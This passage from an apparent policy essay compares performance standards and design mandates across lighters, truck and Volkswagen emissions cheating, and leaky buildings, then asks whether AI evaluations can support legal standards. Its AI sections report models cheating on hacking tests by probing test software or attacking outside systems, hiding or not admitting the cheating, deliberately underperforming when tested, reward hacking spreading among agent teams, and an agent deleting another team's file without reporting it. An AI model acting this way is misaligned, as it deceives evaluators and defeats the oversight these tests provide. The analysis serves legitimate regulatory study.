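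The case for performance standards therefore depends on three conditions. Someone must be able to observe the result, the test must resemble real use, and the firm must be unable to pass by tailoring its product only to the test.

### A test with real children

Cigarette lighters meet these conditions unusually well. In the late 1980s, American children under five playing with lighters started about 5,900 house fires each year, killing 170 people. Since 1994 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) has required disposable lighters to have a design that at least 85% of small children in a test cannot operate. Manufacturers choose the mechanism, such as a metal shield that the user must press down before turning the wheel.

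CPSC's *Requirements for Cigarette Lighters, 16 C.F.R. Part 1210* (2005) sets out the test. A panel of 100 children, aged 42 to 51 months, tries a dummy lighter that has no fuel but needs the same force and movements as the real one. The dummy makes a sound or gives a signal whenever a real lighter would have lit. A child who hasn't succeeded after five minutes gets a demonstration and five more minutes. The lighter passes if no more than 10 of the 100 children succeed, and fails if 19 or more do. If 11 to 18 succeed, a second panel of 100 tries it, and the lighter fails if 31 or more of the 200 succeed. The second panel makes it less likely that a borderline lighter will pass or fail by chance.

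Beyond the test, the rule requires the mechanism to reset itself after every use, last as long as the lighter and be hard to disable. Manufacturers must also check lighters from the production line.

In *Study of the effectiveness of the US safety standard*, Smith, Greene and Singh (2002) tested whether the lighter standard had worked. They were CPSC staff assessing their own agency's standard, but their method was sensible. Fires might have become rarer for other reasons, such as a fall in smoking, so they compared fires started by under-fives with fires started by older children, whom the standard did not aim to protect. Under-fives started 71% of these fires before the standard and 48% after it. Adjusted for population, this was a 58% fall relative to the older group. Smith and colleagues estimate that the standard prevented 3,300 fires, 100 deaths and 660 injuries in 1998. If the new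 lighters also stopped some older children from starting fires, the true effect was larger.

Even a realistic test can miss something that matters. Coglianese describes how American regulators required medicine bottles that children couldn't open, and manufacturers produced bottles that many adults couldn't open either, so some adults left the caps off and put children at risk again. Early air bags passed a test that used dummies the size of an average man, then killed children and small adults in otherwise minor crashes. Nobody had cheated in either case, and the regulators responded by writing better tests, in which adults as well as children tried the bottles and the cars carried dummies of several sizes.

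### Trucks that were clean for 20 minutes

In the 1990s, American truck engines had to meet a limit on nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, in a 20-minute laboratory test that imitated city driving. By then, computers controlled when fuel entered the cylinders. Injecting the fuel earlier improves fuel economy but produces more nitrogen oxides. Manufacturers programmed their engines to inject late under test conditions and early on long stretches of highway. The EPA estimated that this improved fuel economy by 4 to 8% (Morriss, Yandle and Dorchak, 2004, *Regulating by Litigation*).

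On the highway, the diesel engines emitted up to three times the limit. The Department of Justice's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement with Diesel Engine Industry* (1998) reported that 1.3 million engines were affected and that their excess emissions exceeded 1.3 million tons in 1998 alone, as much as 65 million cars would have produced. Coglianese and Nash's *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* reports that the excess may have contributed to more than 4,100 early deaths.

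In October 1998, seven engine manufacturers with 95% of the American market agreed to a settlement worth more than $1 billion. The civil penalty of $83.4 million was a record for an environmental case at the time, but it came to only about $64 per engine. Most of the rest, more than $850 million by the EPA's estimate, was for cleaner engines, repairs and new testing.

The manufacturers denied breaking the law. Both sides accepted that the engines were clean in the test and dirtier on the highway, but disagreed about whether the limit applied outside the test. Caterpillar called highway driving "an area where we believed the regulations did not apply". Twenty years earlier, it had told the EPA that manufacturers had to design engines for whatever test the agency set. This argument has some merit. Morriss and colleagues point out that engines tuned for the American test did badly on the European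 one, and vice versa, which can happen without any bad intent.

No trial resolved the question. The companies had only temporary permission to sell their 1998 engines and needed the EPA's approval for the next year's. A vice president of the truck maker Mack said the agency had "held a gun to our head", according to Transport Topics' *'EPA Betrayed Us'*.

The EPA said it learned of the problem in 1997, when it retested an engine that had failed and began measuring emissions from trucks on the road. Morriss and colleagues argue that some of its staff had known since 1991, when Mercedes-Benz showed officials that a competitor's engine changed its timing once it had run for longer than the test. Caterpillar helped pay for their research, but they cite specific meetings and documents, many of them from a congressional staff report. If they are right, weak enforcement let the problem continue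 for six years. On either account, the problem began with the test, because 20 minutes of simulated city driving could not show how much a truck pollutes on the highway.

### Volkswagen

*The Law of the Test* (2017), Coglianese and Nash's full study of the truck case, argues that flexibility itself invites this behaviour, because a firm free to choose its methods can choose one that passes the test and defeats the regulator's purpose. Volkswagen went further than the truck makers. From the 2009 model year, it sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the official laboratory procedure and turned the pollution controls down at other times. On the road, the cars emitted 10 to 40 times the limit for nitrogen oxides. The scandal affected nearly 600,000 vehicles in the United States and about 11 million worldwide.

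Outside researchers, not regulators, discovered this. The International Council on Clean Transportation, the research group that published He and Jin's history, commissioned West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars with portable meters. Two of them, both Volkswagens, far exceeded the emissions limit. After the results came out in May 2014, Volkswagen blamed a technical fault and recalled cars for a software update that didn't solve the problem. It admitted the truth in September 2015, only after the EPA and California's air regulator refused to approve its 2016 diesels without a proper explanation. The main American settlement came to $14.7 billion.

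The official test was predictable enough for software to recognise, which is also a worry with tests of AI models. But enforcement is more to blame here than in the truck case. The law expressly prohibited such devices, the EPA had seen a similar trick in trucks nearly 20 years earlier, and one of its engineers had invented the portable meter. Regulators had left diesel cars out of their routine checks because diesels made up less than 1% of the American market.

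### New Zealand's leaky buildings

In 1991 New Zealand replaced its detailed building rules with a code that set broad goals and let builders decide how to meet them. Builders took up a Mediterranean style with seamless outer cladding. Separately, they began to use untreated timber for the frames. Many walls had no cavity to drain water, so rain that got behind the cladding stayed there and the frames rotted.

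The accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated in 2009 that the problem affected between 22,000 and 89,000 homes. Regulatory Toolkit's *Regulating the Building Industry* reports that they put the cost at NZ$11.3 billion in 2008 prices, based on a consensus figure of 42,000 homes. An expert panel expected 89,000 homes to fail at a cost of almost NZ$23 billion, though officials thought this was probably too high, according to Building Today's *Weathertightness*. Many of the builders and architects had traded through limited companies that no longer existed and so could not be made to pay for the rot, another instance of the judgment-proof problem. Most of the liability therefore fell on local councils, and the central government then subsidised repairs.

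May blames the way the code was enforced more than the idea of a performance standard. The law did not require inspections during construction. It let private certifiers, many of them poorly trained, compete with councils to approve buildings, so developers could choose whichever approver was easiest to satisfy. Similar cladding leaked in Vancouver and parts of the United States, where the rules were more prescriptive, and Vancouver suspended its use until Canada had updated its code. May concludes that the leaks would still have happened under New Zealand's old rules, but that somebody would very likely have dealt with them before they became a crisis.

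The standard itself was incomplete, though. Its requirement for keeping out rain was little more than a verbal statement, which made it closer to a general duty than to a performance standard. One of the official inquiries that May cites found that the code had too little detail about moisture from outside and no approved methods for keeping buildings weathertight.

Mumford (2010), in *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, puts more weight on the change in the type of rule. Under the old rules, building methods changed a little at a time and the industry learned from its mistakes. The new code allowed much bigger changes, and nothing replaced the old ways of pooling lessons. This seems right, and it limits May's defence of the standard. An inspector with modest training can check that a wall has a drainage cavity, but predicting whether a new kind of wall will leak in ten years takes far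 more knowledge. Poor inspection therefore does more damage under a performance standard than under a rule that specifies the parts.

Zuccollo and Hensen (2012), in *Weathertight buildings*, ask whether the reform was a net loss. They cite a rough calculation by Brent Layton of a net cost of about NZ$1.4 billion in 1991 terms. A productivity gain of 1.8% a year from freer building methods would have offset that cost, though they say only that this may have happened. Even if it did, the gains would have been spread thinly, while some families had a house they could neither sell nor afford to repair. Zuccollo and Hensen accept that a law of this kind cannot last without some plan for large losses that fall on a few people.

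### Mending the tests

Regulators have generally kept their performance standards and tried to improve the tests. The 1998 truck settlement added a test at 13 combinations of engine speed and load to better represent highway driving. It also capped emissions at about 1.25 times the normal limit across a wide range of driving conditions.

Broader limits reduce some of the flexibility that makes performance standards attractive. A General Motors engineer complained that an engine now had to meet the same limit climbing a steep hill with a full load as going downhill empty. Morriss and colleagues also object to how the EPA made the change, because it could have revised the test at any time through its normal procedure, which would have let the public comment on the costs and benefits.

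Testing on the road was the more important fix. The first portable meters were not accurate enough to use in court, but they were cheap, and the EPA could use them to choose which engines to examine in the laboratory. EPA (2005) then required manufacturers to measure the emissions of their own diesel engines in use, starting with the 2007 models. After the Volkswagen scandal, the agency warned carmakers that it might test any car under any conditions likely in normal driving. Tests that the regulator can change are harder to detect with software. Federal rules also back up the standard for heavy trucks with a ban on defeat devices (eCFR, *Prohibition of defeat devices*).

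Better measurement helps little if the law defines compliance by the laboratory test. California required cars to have a monitor that would detect leaks of fuel vapour, and Toyota's monitors worked in the laboratory. In 1997, officials borrowed Toyotas from government employees, punched a tiny hole in each car's vapour system and drove the cars around. The monitors failed to detect the leaks. California ordered Toyota to recall about 337,700 vehicles. Toyota replied that the rule required the monitor to run only under laboratory test conditions, and California lost the case. California later rewrote the rule so that monitors had to run often enough in ordinary driving.

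Even the improved truck tests left a gap. The federal laboratory test did not cover idling or crawling through traffic, according to *Truck Loopholes 101* by the Union of Concerned Scientists, which expected the EPA to add a test for these conditions. In such driving, a truck's catalyst can cool to below about 200°C and stop working properly, so emissions rise sharply. The EPA issued new nitrogen oxide standards for trucks in 2023. In July 2026 it proposed amendments that NRDC (2026) and other environmental groups say would deeply undermine the expected reductions.

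Checking products in use works for exhausts because a meter shows the pollution at once and the manufacturer can still repair the engine. It works less well for houses, where the damage may take years to appear. New Zealand's replacement building law of 2004 kept performance standards but was more prescriptive. Mumford suggests treating new building methods as explicit experiments and relying more on expert judgement of how they will perform. Where these measures cannot control the risk, Mumford would return to small steps and trial and error in high-risk areas, and accept slower innovation.

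## Can the dangers of an AI model be measured well enough to set a standard?

A performance standard for AI could fail because of its test, as the diesel limits did. Developers and government institutes already run tests, called evaluations, before a model's release to find out what it can do or how it tends to behave. If a law relied on such a test, whether a company may sell its product could depend on the score, so the company would have a strong reason to dispute the score or game the test.

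### From a feared harm to a pass mark

An evaluation of a dangerous capability starts with a harm, such as an epidemic that a novice causes with a model's help. The tester works out what the novice would have to do, looks for the steps where most novices would fail, and identifies the abilities a model would need to help them past those steps. The tester then writes safe tasks that require the same abilities, decides what tools and how much time the model gets, and scores the results. Finally, somebody has to choose the score at which the developer must add safeguards or hold the model back.

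The tasks in a test can be very different from the harm in question. OpenAI wanted to know whether its models could act without a person directing them. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the ability to complete software engineering tasks alone was a key part of the "Medium" risk level for autonomy. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real faults from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of each fault and the unrepaired code, and automatic tests check whether its repair works. Fixing such faults takes some independence, but it is not obvious how many a model must fix before anybody should worry.

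Developers often define the cut-off in words rather than numbers. OpenAI's "High" level for speeding up AI research, as quoted in ptd's *Pham_Truong_Dat's Shortform* (2026), means an effect equal to giving every OpenAI researcher an extra, highly capable engineer. In Montgomery and colleagues' terms, that is a requirement without a criterion. A company can apply it to itself by judgement, but an inspector who disagreed would have no number to cite.

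Even with good tasks and a clear cut-off, chance affects the result. Suppose the novice trial, with its limit of five percentage points, has 100 people in each group. If the true success rates are 10% without the model and 20% with it, the model is well over the limit, but the trial will still show a rise of five points or less about 18% of the time and let a dangerous model through (a false pass). A model that gives no help would fail the trial about 10% of the time (a false block). With 1,000 people in each group, both errors almost disappear. Spending more on a larger trial can therefore reduce errors caused by chance, but it does much less about errors that push the score the same way every time.

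### Getting the best out of a model

A model's score depends partly on how well the tester sets it up. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal, and people can solve all of them. The low scores of GPT-5.6 Sol puzzled its developer, OpenAI, whose *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced them to the test software. When OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories, the score tripled. With the new settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the public leaderboard had solved more than the first.

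Later models show the same gap. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, now reports results for two setups. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted setup uses software suited to each developer's models to preserve their internal reasoning between moves. The figures below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

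| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

If a law blocked every model that scored above 80% on ARC-AGI-3, all three models would be legal when tested in the standard setup and illegal when tested in the adapted one. ARC-AGI-3 does not measure anything dangerous, but scores on a test of hacking or laboratory skill could depend on the setup in the same way.

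Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the high score to the software around the model. That is a fair complaint when the aim is to compare developers, because the standard setup treats them all alike. The higher score matters more for safety, because a criminal will use whichever setup works and the adapted software doesn't solve any puzzles itself. It only lets the model keep using what it has already worked out.

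The tester also has to choose how much reasoning to allow. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. The medium run cost more, $48,090 compared with $26,098, because the model took more moves to finish each game. A regulator who chose medium effort to save money could therefore have spent more and badly underestimated the model's ability.

The developer knows best how to get a high score, but a law might give it a reason not to. OpenAI advertises the 99.9% in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. If a high score prevented release, OpenAI would presumably prefer the 62.7%, and could truthfully say that it came from the standard setup. OpenAI looked for the two missing settings because the low score puzzled it, but a developer whose model had just passed a danger test would have no such motive. The test should therefore be run by somebody who wants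 the score to be high and has the same access to the model as the developer. Even then, users may find a setup that scores higher after release, so the pass mark needs a safety margin, and nobody knows how wide it should be.

### Tests that models have already seen

SWE-bench Verified was a leading test for about 18 months. OpenAI created it in August 2024 from 1,699 problems in an older test. Software engineers checked the problems, three to a problem, and OpenAI kept 500. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the test, and it advised other developers to do the same. The research group Epoch AI also labels the test "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

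One problem was that models had seen some of the answers. The faults and their repairs are public, and developers train their models on public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the test, and all three could reproduce some of the original repairs or problem descriptions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave exact details of one problem from just its identification number. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone.

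The problems were almost impossible to solve because the automatic tests were faulty. OpenAI examined 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, could not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. The engineers found serious defects in 59.4% of these problems. Some tests accepted only a repair that used a particular function name that the description never mentioned. Others checked for features that the description had left out.

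These two defects push the score in opposite directions. About 82 of the 500 problems had serious faults, so a model that solved every sound problem and no faulty one would have scored about 84%. The best models had reached 80.9%. At that level, another point might have come from better programming or from remembering a function name, and no one could tell which from the score alone.

A model that has seen a test of dangerous capability in training will look more capable than it is, so it can be wrongly blocked. This inconveniences the developer but is fairly safe for everyone else. Prior exposure is more dangerous with tests of good behaviour, such as whether a model refuses to help with a weapon. A developer can train its model to refuse the test questions and hardly any others, so that it passes when it shouldn't.

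Keeping the questions secret helps, and OpenAI now recommends tests that experts write privately. But secrecy is awkward in a law. The official test for lighters can safely be published because a lighter can't memorise it, so a manufacturer can read the test, build to it and challenge the result. AI developers may not be able to do the same. In August 2026, Hiscott and colleagues reported that the White House had announced a framework for evaluating frontier models but was not releasing it to the public. A reasonable compromise would be to run the test like a school examination, with a public syllabus and pass mark but new questions each time.

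### Artificial tasks and cheating

A test also has to resemble the real activity. This is manageable for AI with a single job. Coglianese and Crum point out that testers can test an AI-assisted braking system the same way as any other brakes. A general-purpose model has no single use, so testers can at best imitate a few dangerous ones, and the imitations leave things out. Participants in the novice trial, for example, don't have to buy regulated materials or avoid the police.

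Tests of hacking ability show how artificial tasks can mislead. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) hides a string of letters and numbers in a simulated computer system, and the model has to break in and find it. Each task has rules about which systems the model may attack. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model the institute checked for cheating tried it at least some of the time. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked the computer they were running on, or probed the test software to see if it would leak the answer.

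In one case, AISI had set up a task wrongly, making it impossible to solve. The model tried to get into AISI's testing systems by writing and running code on an outside internet service, and the attempt set off a security alert. It did no damage, but AISI admits that the attempt might have succeeded against weaker security.

A model that cheats on a test can get credit for a skill it lacks. NIST, the American standards agency, found agents solving tasks with information they would not have had in the situation the test imitated. AISI reviews its records by hand before publishing capability results and believes that no undetected cheating has raised its published figures. It also reports that cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent testing group. A model that escapes its test environment to steal the answer may be worse at the set task than its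 score suggests, but it has shown another ability that should worry regulators at least as much.

Asking a model whether it cheated doesn't work well. Models often didn't admit to cheating, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. AISI used another AI model to search the records, but that model can miss cases, so AISI treats its figures as minimums.

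A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to do this, but a capable language model might do it without anyone intending it. If the model does worse than it could, a low score doesn't show that it lacks the ability. Mowshowitz (2026) treats this as a practical concern in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Testers can make their tasks more like ordinary work and compare the results with what the model does in actual use, but for the rarest and worst harms there is little actual use to compare with.

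### What pass mark could a law defend?

Cheating might suit a performance standard, because testers can count it. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that rates for the 20 models tested ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

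A legislature could use these figures to set a limit, but the choice would be hard to justify. A 1% limit would allow GPT-6.2 Astra and exclude its sister model GPT-6.2 Sol, which cheated in 1.1% of runs. A 5% limit would allow six or seven models, all from OpenAI and Anthropic. A 20% limit would also allow all of Google's Gemini 4 models, which cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs. Each limit would determine which companies may sell their products, but the data don't show how much harm it would prevent, whereas officials regulating cigarette lighters could at least count the fires afterwards.

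The figures are also imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 4.1%, with a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%. It would pass a 5% limit even though its true rate could easily be above 5%. A stricter law could require the top of the range to be under the limit, which Opus 5.5 would fail. Halving the margin would take roughly four times as many scenarios. Repeating the existing scenarios would help less, because a model that cheats once in a scenario will probably do it again.

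More basically, a model may not have a single cheating rate. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six frontier models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved to a new problem with an empty record, 70% cheated again. The same models rarely cheated when they worked alone, so a certificate based on tests of single agents might be of little use to a company that runs them in teams.

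Different testers also look for different things. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra aims for what an AI grader will like even when the user wants something else. Yet the same model had the lowest rate in Gray Swan's test. These findings could both be right, because pleasing a grader is a different fault from breaking into a forbidden system. A single percentage also hides how serious the cheating is, because it counts each cheat equally, however trivial or harmful. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file another team was still using and didn't report it, which counts as one cheat.

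A legal limit would be easier to defend if it covered particular serious acts, such as attacking a computer outside the task. Most people would accept a limit near zero for such acts, and nobody would need to decide how many small cheats equal one large one. But it takes many runs to rule out rare acts. If a tester sees none in 300 independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases in a company test, and that GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. That is a big improvement, but how confident we can be that the true rate is near zero depends on the number of cases.

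Gray Swan's test of safeguards against biological misuse is closer to the pathogen example. It measures the chance that a single attempt to get forbidden help succeeds, which was 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. A limit of 3% per attempt would be less strict than it sounds. If attempts were independent, a person who kept trying would have an even chance of at least one success after 24 attempts on the first model and 11 on the second. Real attempts are not fully independent, and one success might not give the person anything useful. Still, the law should set its limit for a persistent attacker, perhaps as the chance of success over several days with the developer's monitoring switched on.

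### Counting computing power instead

Lawmakers often settle for a compute threshold because computing power is much easier to check than danger. Suppose a developer has 30,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Together they perform 1.2 × 10^19 operations a second, so they will pass a threshold of 10^26 operations after about 96 days. The developer can calculate this before training starts, when there is no model to evaluate yet. An inspector can check the developer's figure against its chip purchases and electricity bills without having to judge what makes a model dangerous.

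LawAI's *The Governance Misspecification Problem* uses an example from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer to explain the appeal of proxies. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour forbids some safe driving and allows some dangerous driving, but it is easier to follow and enforce than an instruction to drive safely. A proxy can therefore be worth using even though it catches some harmless cases and misses some harmful ones. But a fixed proxy can become outdated when technology changes. In 1992 the US Congress passed a law on home music recording, expecting digital tape recorders to become widespread soon. The law's definition of a digital recording left out anything stored on a computer's hard drive, so a court later decided that the law didn't cover an early MP3 player.

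Better algorithms could do the same to a compute threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that they halve the computing power needed for a given ability every year. A model that needed 10^26 operations when the law passed would need 1.25 × 10^25 three years later, and a developer could train it well below the threshold. The regulator could lower the threshold, but it would then catch more models that used the same computing power for something harmless or used it inefficiently. Some abilities need very little computing power. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, scored 35.69% on the public version of ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of reasoning puzzles.

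The threshold also doesn't count computing power used after training, as the small model o1-mini showed in 2024. GPT-6 Astra scored both 38.6% and 99.9% with the same number of training operations. A regulator could add the operations a model uses while answering, but those depend on the customer and can vary from question to question.

A firm can also stay just below the threshold. LawAI gives the example of the 1967 treaty that forbade countries to place nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union developed missiles that travelled along an orbital path but came down before completing a full circle, so they were not legally "in orbit". A developer could similarly stop training at 9.9 × 10^25 operations and improve the model by other means.

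For these reasons, a threshold is much better for deciding which developers must have their models tested than for deciding which models are dangerous. A developer whose harmless model is wrongly included pays for an unnecessary test, but a law that treats every model below the threshold as safe could do far more harm by missing a dangerous one.

### How good does a test have to be?

A bad test can still be better than none, depending on how harmful its mistakes are. As an invented example, suppose developers want to release 100 models, 5 of which are dangerous. Let H be the harm from passing a dangerous model and c the loss from blocking a safe one, such as the medical research it would have helped with.

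Suppose 5 of 100 models are dangerous, each dangerous model that is released costs H, and each safe model that is blocked costs c. Test A misses 20% of the dangerous models and wrongly blocks 10% of the safe ones. On average, it lets through one dangerous model and blocks 9.5 safe ones, for a total cost of H + 9.5c. Test B is stricter, missing only 5% of the dangerous models but wrongly blocking 30% of the safe ones, for a total cost of 0.25H + 28.5c. Banning all 100 models blocks every safe one and costs 95c, while having no rule costs 5H.

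| Harm of a false pass | No rule | Test A | Test B | Ban | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H = c | 5c | 10.5c | 28.75c | 95c | No rule |
| H = 10c | 50c | 19.5c | 31c | 95c | Test A |
| H = 100c | 500c | 109.5c | 53.5c | 95c | Test B |
| H = 1,000c | 5,000c | 1,009.5c | 278.5c | 95c | Ban |

Test A becomes better than no rule when H is more than about 2.4 times c. Test B becomes better than Test A when H reaches about 25 times c, and a ban becomes better than Test B at 266 times c. Test B is the best choice over a wide range, even though about 86% of the models it blocks are safe, because letting a dangerous model through does so much more harm than blocking a safe one.

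A and B could even be the same test with different pass marks. A lower limit on the dangerous skill catches more dangerous models, but also more safe ones. Better science can reduce both errors at once, but it can't determine where to put the limit. That depends on H and c, which are partly political judgements about how much a society would give up to avoid a disaster.

For frontier AI, H is the least certain figure. If a dangerous model that passes has a one in 1,000 chance of causing the $1 trillion epidemic, H is $1 billion. If a false block delays a safe model by two months and c is therefore $20 million, H is 50 times c, and Test B is best. If the chance of an epidemic is one in 10,000, H is only 5 times c, and Test A is best. If it is one in 100, H is 500 times c, and a ban is cheapest. It is easier to estimate c, using lost sales, but those leave out most of what users gain, and a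 permanent block would cost far more than a short delay. If c and H were both $1 billion, the government would do best to have no rule.

Nobody knows what share of models is dangerous either. If it were 1 in 100 instead of 5 in 100, Test A would be worth having only when H was more than about 12 times c. Test B would be better than Test A once H passed 132 times c, and a ban would be better than Test B once H passed about 1,390 times c. A government that overestimates the share of dangerous models will therefore choose rules that are too strict.

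The example also assumes that harm rises with each dangerous model that gets through. If the models are open-weight, one might do as much harm as several, because anybody who wants to misuse it can download it. If the test's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the five gets through is about 67% with Test A and 23% with Test B. But the errors may not be independent, because developers use similar methods. A test that fails to draw out a skill in one model may fail with the others too, and in the worst case it would miss all five.

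The error rates of the tests are also unknown, but testers can measure how often a test misses dangerous models if they have some models that they already know to be dangerous. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) solves a similar problem for cheating, where human and AI judges can both be unreliable. It puts detectable shortcuts into the tasks, so that the tester can tell automatically and reliably when a model takes one. For dangerous skills, a tester could train a harmless stand-in skill into a model, teach the model to hide it, and count how often another team's evaluation finds it. This would give a miss rate only for the kinds of hiding that the tester had thought of, and the miss rate for other kinds would probably be higher.

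## When should the law prescribe how a system is built?

If tests can't measure a model's danger well, a government can instead tell developers which precautions to take. American biology laboratories work this way. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung et al., 2024) describes the official biosafety levels, which list specific containment measures for each class of germ, down to where to put the handwashing sink. A performance standard for escaped germs would be little use, because an outbreak might be the first sign that a laboratory had failed to meet it.

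Design mandates are also easy to check, since an inspector can see whether a required sink is there. They tell firms exactly what to do, and Montgomery and colleagues note that some small firms would rather follow an instruction than pay to find their own way of meeting a target. That matters little to a frontier developer with thousands of engineers, but it could matter to a university group building a biology tool.

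The main drawback of a design mandate is that it can keep firms using an old precaution after someone has found a better one. It also guarantees a market for the required equipment, so sellers have a reason to lobby for it. A clause that accepts equivalent measures is only a partial remedy, because a firm must pay to develop the alternative without knowing whether the regulator will accept it. A mandate therefore works best when the regulator knows of an effective precaution, the firms are similar enough for it to suit them all, and the technology changes slowly.

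### The third brake light

Since the 1986 model year, new American cars have had to carry a third brake light, mounted high in the centre of the rear. A performance standard would have been hard to write, because no test of a single car can measure how often other drivers will run into it. But the regulator knew of a promising precaution, because in trials with taxis and company cars the extra light had roughly halved the kind of crash it was meant to prevent. The same light also suits nearly every car, and braking hasn't changed much since.

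The road safety agency's long-term evaluation, published in 1998, found a much smaller effect. The light reduced rear impacts by 8.5% in 1987 but by only 4.3% between 1989 and 1995, presumably because drivers got used to it. The agency still expected the lights to prevent roughly 200,000 crashes a year once every car and light truck had one, saving $655 million a year in property damage and related expenses, at a cost of $206 million. The regulator had badly overestimated the light's effect but was still right to require it, because it was cheap. With an expensive AI precaution, a similar overestimate would be more likely to lead a regulator to require something that wasn't worth its cost.

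### When detail pays for itself

Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) gives a general account of when lawmakers should settle the details in advance. Lawmakers decide what a rule, such as a speed limit, requires before anybody acts, whereas a court or official decides what a standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", requires when applying it afterwards. The word "standard" is confusing here, because a performance standard with a number in it is a rule in Kaplow's sense. Schuett and colleagues call the vague kind a principle, which is clearer. Rules usually take more work to write, but principles take more work to interpret each time somebody applies them, so a rule is worth the extra work when the same situation comes up often.

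Suppose a regulator spends $2 million working out a detailed security rule for AI developers, and checking each new model against it costs $10,000. Writing the principle "keep models secure" instead would cost only $200,000, but lawyers and engineers would then spend $100,000 per model deciding what it means. The rule costs $1.8 million more at the start and saves $90,000 per model, so it breaks even after 20 models. Six developers that each release three models a year would reach that number in a little over a year.

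This assumes that the rule does not become outdated. Over three years, those developers release 54 models, and the principle costs $5.6 million in total. The cost of the rule depends on how often the regulator must repeat the research.

| How long each version of the rule lasts | Versions needed | Cost of the rule | Cost of the principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1 | $2.54 million | $5.6 million |
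| 18 months | 2 | $4.54 million | $5.6 million |
| 1 year | 3 | $6.54 million | $5.6 million |
| 6 months | 6 | $12.54 million | $5.6 million |

These figures cover only the cost of running the law. Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to comply with the law when they can find out cheaply beforehand what it requires. This favours rules for catastrophic harms, because a court that defines "secure" after an epidemic does so too late to prevent it. But developers may follow an outdated rule exactly and be no safer for it.

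Kaplow separates when a law's content is settled from how detailed it is. A speed limit is settled in advance but very simple, while a court can apply an elaborate test after the event. So a legislature that wants certainty doesn't need a long technical annex, and can pass a rule as short as "No copies of the model on laptops".

### How specific, and who decides?

Schuett and colleagues, most of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, set out how to make this choice for frontier AI. They first determine an upper limit on how specific a requirement should be. The limit depends on how well people understand the risk, whether it is clear what would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters, and how far the developers' interests match the public's.

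The legislature, the regulator or a body that writes voluntary technical standards could fill in the detail of the rules. Whoever does it needs expertise, suitable incentives and a quick way to make changes. Legislatures are usually the slowest, but standards bodies can also be slow because they often need agreement among many parties.

The British government published a list of nine safety practices before its 2023 AI safety summit. Schuett and colleagues asked both questions about each practice.

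| Practice | How specific in 2024? | Who fills in the detail? |
|---|---|---|
| Company policies that tie safeguards to a model's abilities | Abstract | Developers, with the regulator watching |
| Evaluations and attempts to break safeguards | Abstract | Developers, who know best how to draw out a model's abilities |
| Reporting to government and the public | Quite specific | Regulator |
| Security against theft | In the middle | Regulator and standards bodies, with national security experts |
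| Channels for outsiders to report flaws | Specific for ordinary software flaws, looser for flaws peculiar to AI | Regulator for the former; more left to standards bodies and developers for the latter |
| Marks that identify AI-generated material | Rather specific | Standards bodies, drawing on developers' expertise |
| Research on AI risks | Abstract, except for giving outsiders access | Government institutes for priorities, researchers for methods |
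| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Abstract | Standards bodies set goals, developers choose techniques |
| Checks on training data | Abstract | Standards bodies may suggest practices |

The more specific recommendations cover practices that AI can borrow from older fields, such as paying outsiders who report software flaws. For other practices, the recommendation is to start with broad principles and close oversight while regulators urgently build up expertise, and to add rules as good practice emerges.

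American nuclear regulation began with detailed rules and moved towards principles from the 1990s, because the rules had failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident and were widely thought too burdensome. But nuclear regulators started out knowing more than the industry, since the military had developed the technology first, whereas AI companies know more than their regulators.

### The 2024 assumptions today

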